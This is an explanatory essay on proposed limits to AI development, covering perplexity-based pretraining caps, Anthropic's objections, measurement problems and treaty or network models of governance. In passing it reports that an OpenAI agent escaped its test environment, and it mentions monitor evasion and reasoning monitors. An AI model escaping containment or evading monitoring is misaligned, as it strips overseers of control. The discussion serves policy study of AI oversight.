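OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's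 monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They also want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

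Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that perplexity misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, developers reward a model for results such as solving a problem or writing working code. The scores below are for four OpenAI models and come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply.

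| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

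Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, since a company could change its training to worsen the score without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one. Companies usually tune their models to do well on tests, but this measure would give them a reason to tune for a worse score.

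Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people want. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

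Even if companies report honestly, their scores might not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models assign a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 12 on the logarithmic scale, the one that splits it into 12 tokens scores 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 16 scores 0.75. Anthropic's models would therefore seem closer to a limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts for comparing companies. Measuring by character instead of by token would remove this particular distortion.

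Pachocki had named several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard later. A flawed limit does seem better than none, as long as it doesn't take the place of a better one.

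Governments could copy a perplexity limit into separate laws, as American states did with the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A compute threshold is much easier to copy, though, because anyone with the records of a training run can count the operations. A perplexity limit requires a tester who has access to the model and keeps the test texts secret, since a company could otherwise train its model to do badly on them. An independent institute could do this without a treaty if companies and governments trusted it, but it is hard to think of one that the American and Chinese governments would both trust today.

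### Changing the limit together

Limits on AI have to change as the technology does. Altman and Brockman want them to loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. If each country decides for itself when that has happened, the country quickest to loosen its limits determines how fast the others loosen theirs. Similarly, in the 1970s, European biologists pressed their governments to match every American relaxation of the rules on recombinant DNA.

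The temptation to be the first to loosen the rules probably grows over time. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep finding better training methods that a limit stopped them from using. Anyone who broke the limit, or stole those methods, could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on the methods as well, though that would be even harder to check.

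Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer and most of the poorer members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. The change then binds every member without further ratification, and parallel national rules have no equivalent procedure.

But a treaty can also make a mistake hard to correct. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only countries that tested a weapon before 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The treaty's members have never amended it. If an AI treaty limited only training compute and needed every member's consent to change, it could become useless as developers learned to get more from the same compute. Under separate national rules, each government could correct its own law without waiting for the others.

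### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding international treaty on AI doesn't cover most of Grace's concerns. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted this convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024, after about two years of negotiation. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, it grew sixteenfold in that time.

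The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Governments must also address risks from other companies, but they can choose their own means instead of applying the convention's duties. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exemptions would cover a secret military project to build superintelligence.

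When the Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, ten parties signed, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU. Canada and Japan signed in early 2025. The convention needed five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, and got none in its first year. China took no part in the negotiations, so it can join only by invitation once the convention is in force.

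The governments that were willing to sign this treaty exempted defence, security and most early research from it, and a treaty on superintelligence would have to cover those areas. But this treaty's purpose is to protect people's rights when governments and companies use AI, so it would be unfair to judge every possible treaty by it.

### Networks without a central authority

Some scholars think there is a middle option between separate national rules and a single world authority. In *A New World Order* (2004), the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter described how regulators, judges and other officials already govern jointly by working with their counterparts abroad. They share information, compare methods and agree on standards, which each country then applies under its own law.

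The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, provides a kind of inspection, a common measure and pressure on holdouts without a treaty. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but its members review how well each country applies them, and it publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks treat listed countries with more caution, so governments try hard to get off the lists. The Task Force has far more leverage over a small country that needs foreign banks than over the United States or China.

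A network can also spread a weakness to all its members. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, writes standards for how much capital banks should hold. These standards also have no legal force of their own. The 2004 version let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, and regulators in many countries accepted estimates that turned out to be much too low in the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies that assess their own models also have a motive to find them safe.

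*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls a deliberate overlap between rules "regulatory interoperability". One form of it is for several countries to write the same technical standard into their laws. If those laws refer to the latest version of the standard, an update changes all of them at once, which is about as close as parallel rules can get to changing a limit simultaneously. The report draws lessons from nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet, including the need to settle definitions and measurements early and build trust through verification. It also notes that copying existing rules keeps things simple but entrenches them, while writing new ones can improve on them but creates more confusion.

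Networks of officials work best when their members want roughly the same thing and have little to fear from one another. American and Chinese AI testers might be able to cooperate this way on the risk of biological weapons. They are less likely to tell each other how to detect a secret project in their own country.

### National laws before a treaty

Parallel rules may also make a treaty easier to reach. Sweden, the United States, Canada and Norway restricted aerosol sprays containing ozone-damaging chemicals in the late 1970s and early 1980s, years before the Montreal Protocol. American companies that already faced limits at home had a reason to want them abroad. The early laws showed that manufacturers could do without the chemicals in spray cans, though replacing them in other uses took longer.

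National laws can delay a treaty. In the 1970s the European Science Foundation argued against a binding European directive on recombinant DNA, citing the similarity of national rules. Governments with weak but matching AI laws could similarly claim that they already had the problem under control.

Perrigo (2026) writes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain would go much further than any existing law by banning superintelligent AI. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere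 in the world.

The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That might already cover some existing models, and other countries would need to agree on the definition before they could match the ban. The pause does not depend on their agreement, however, because the United States would stop first and negotiate afterwards. This would give China unusually good evidence of restraint but leave the United States exposed if China kept building.
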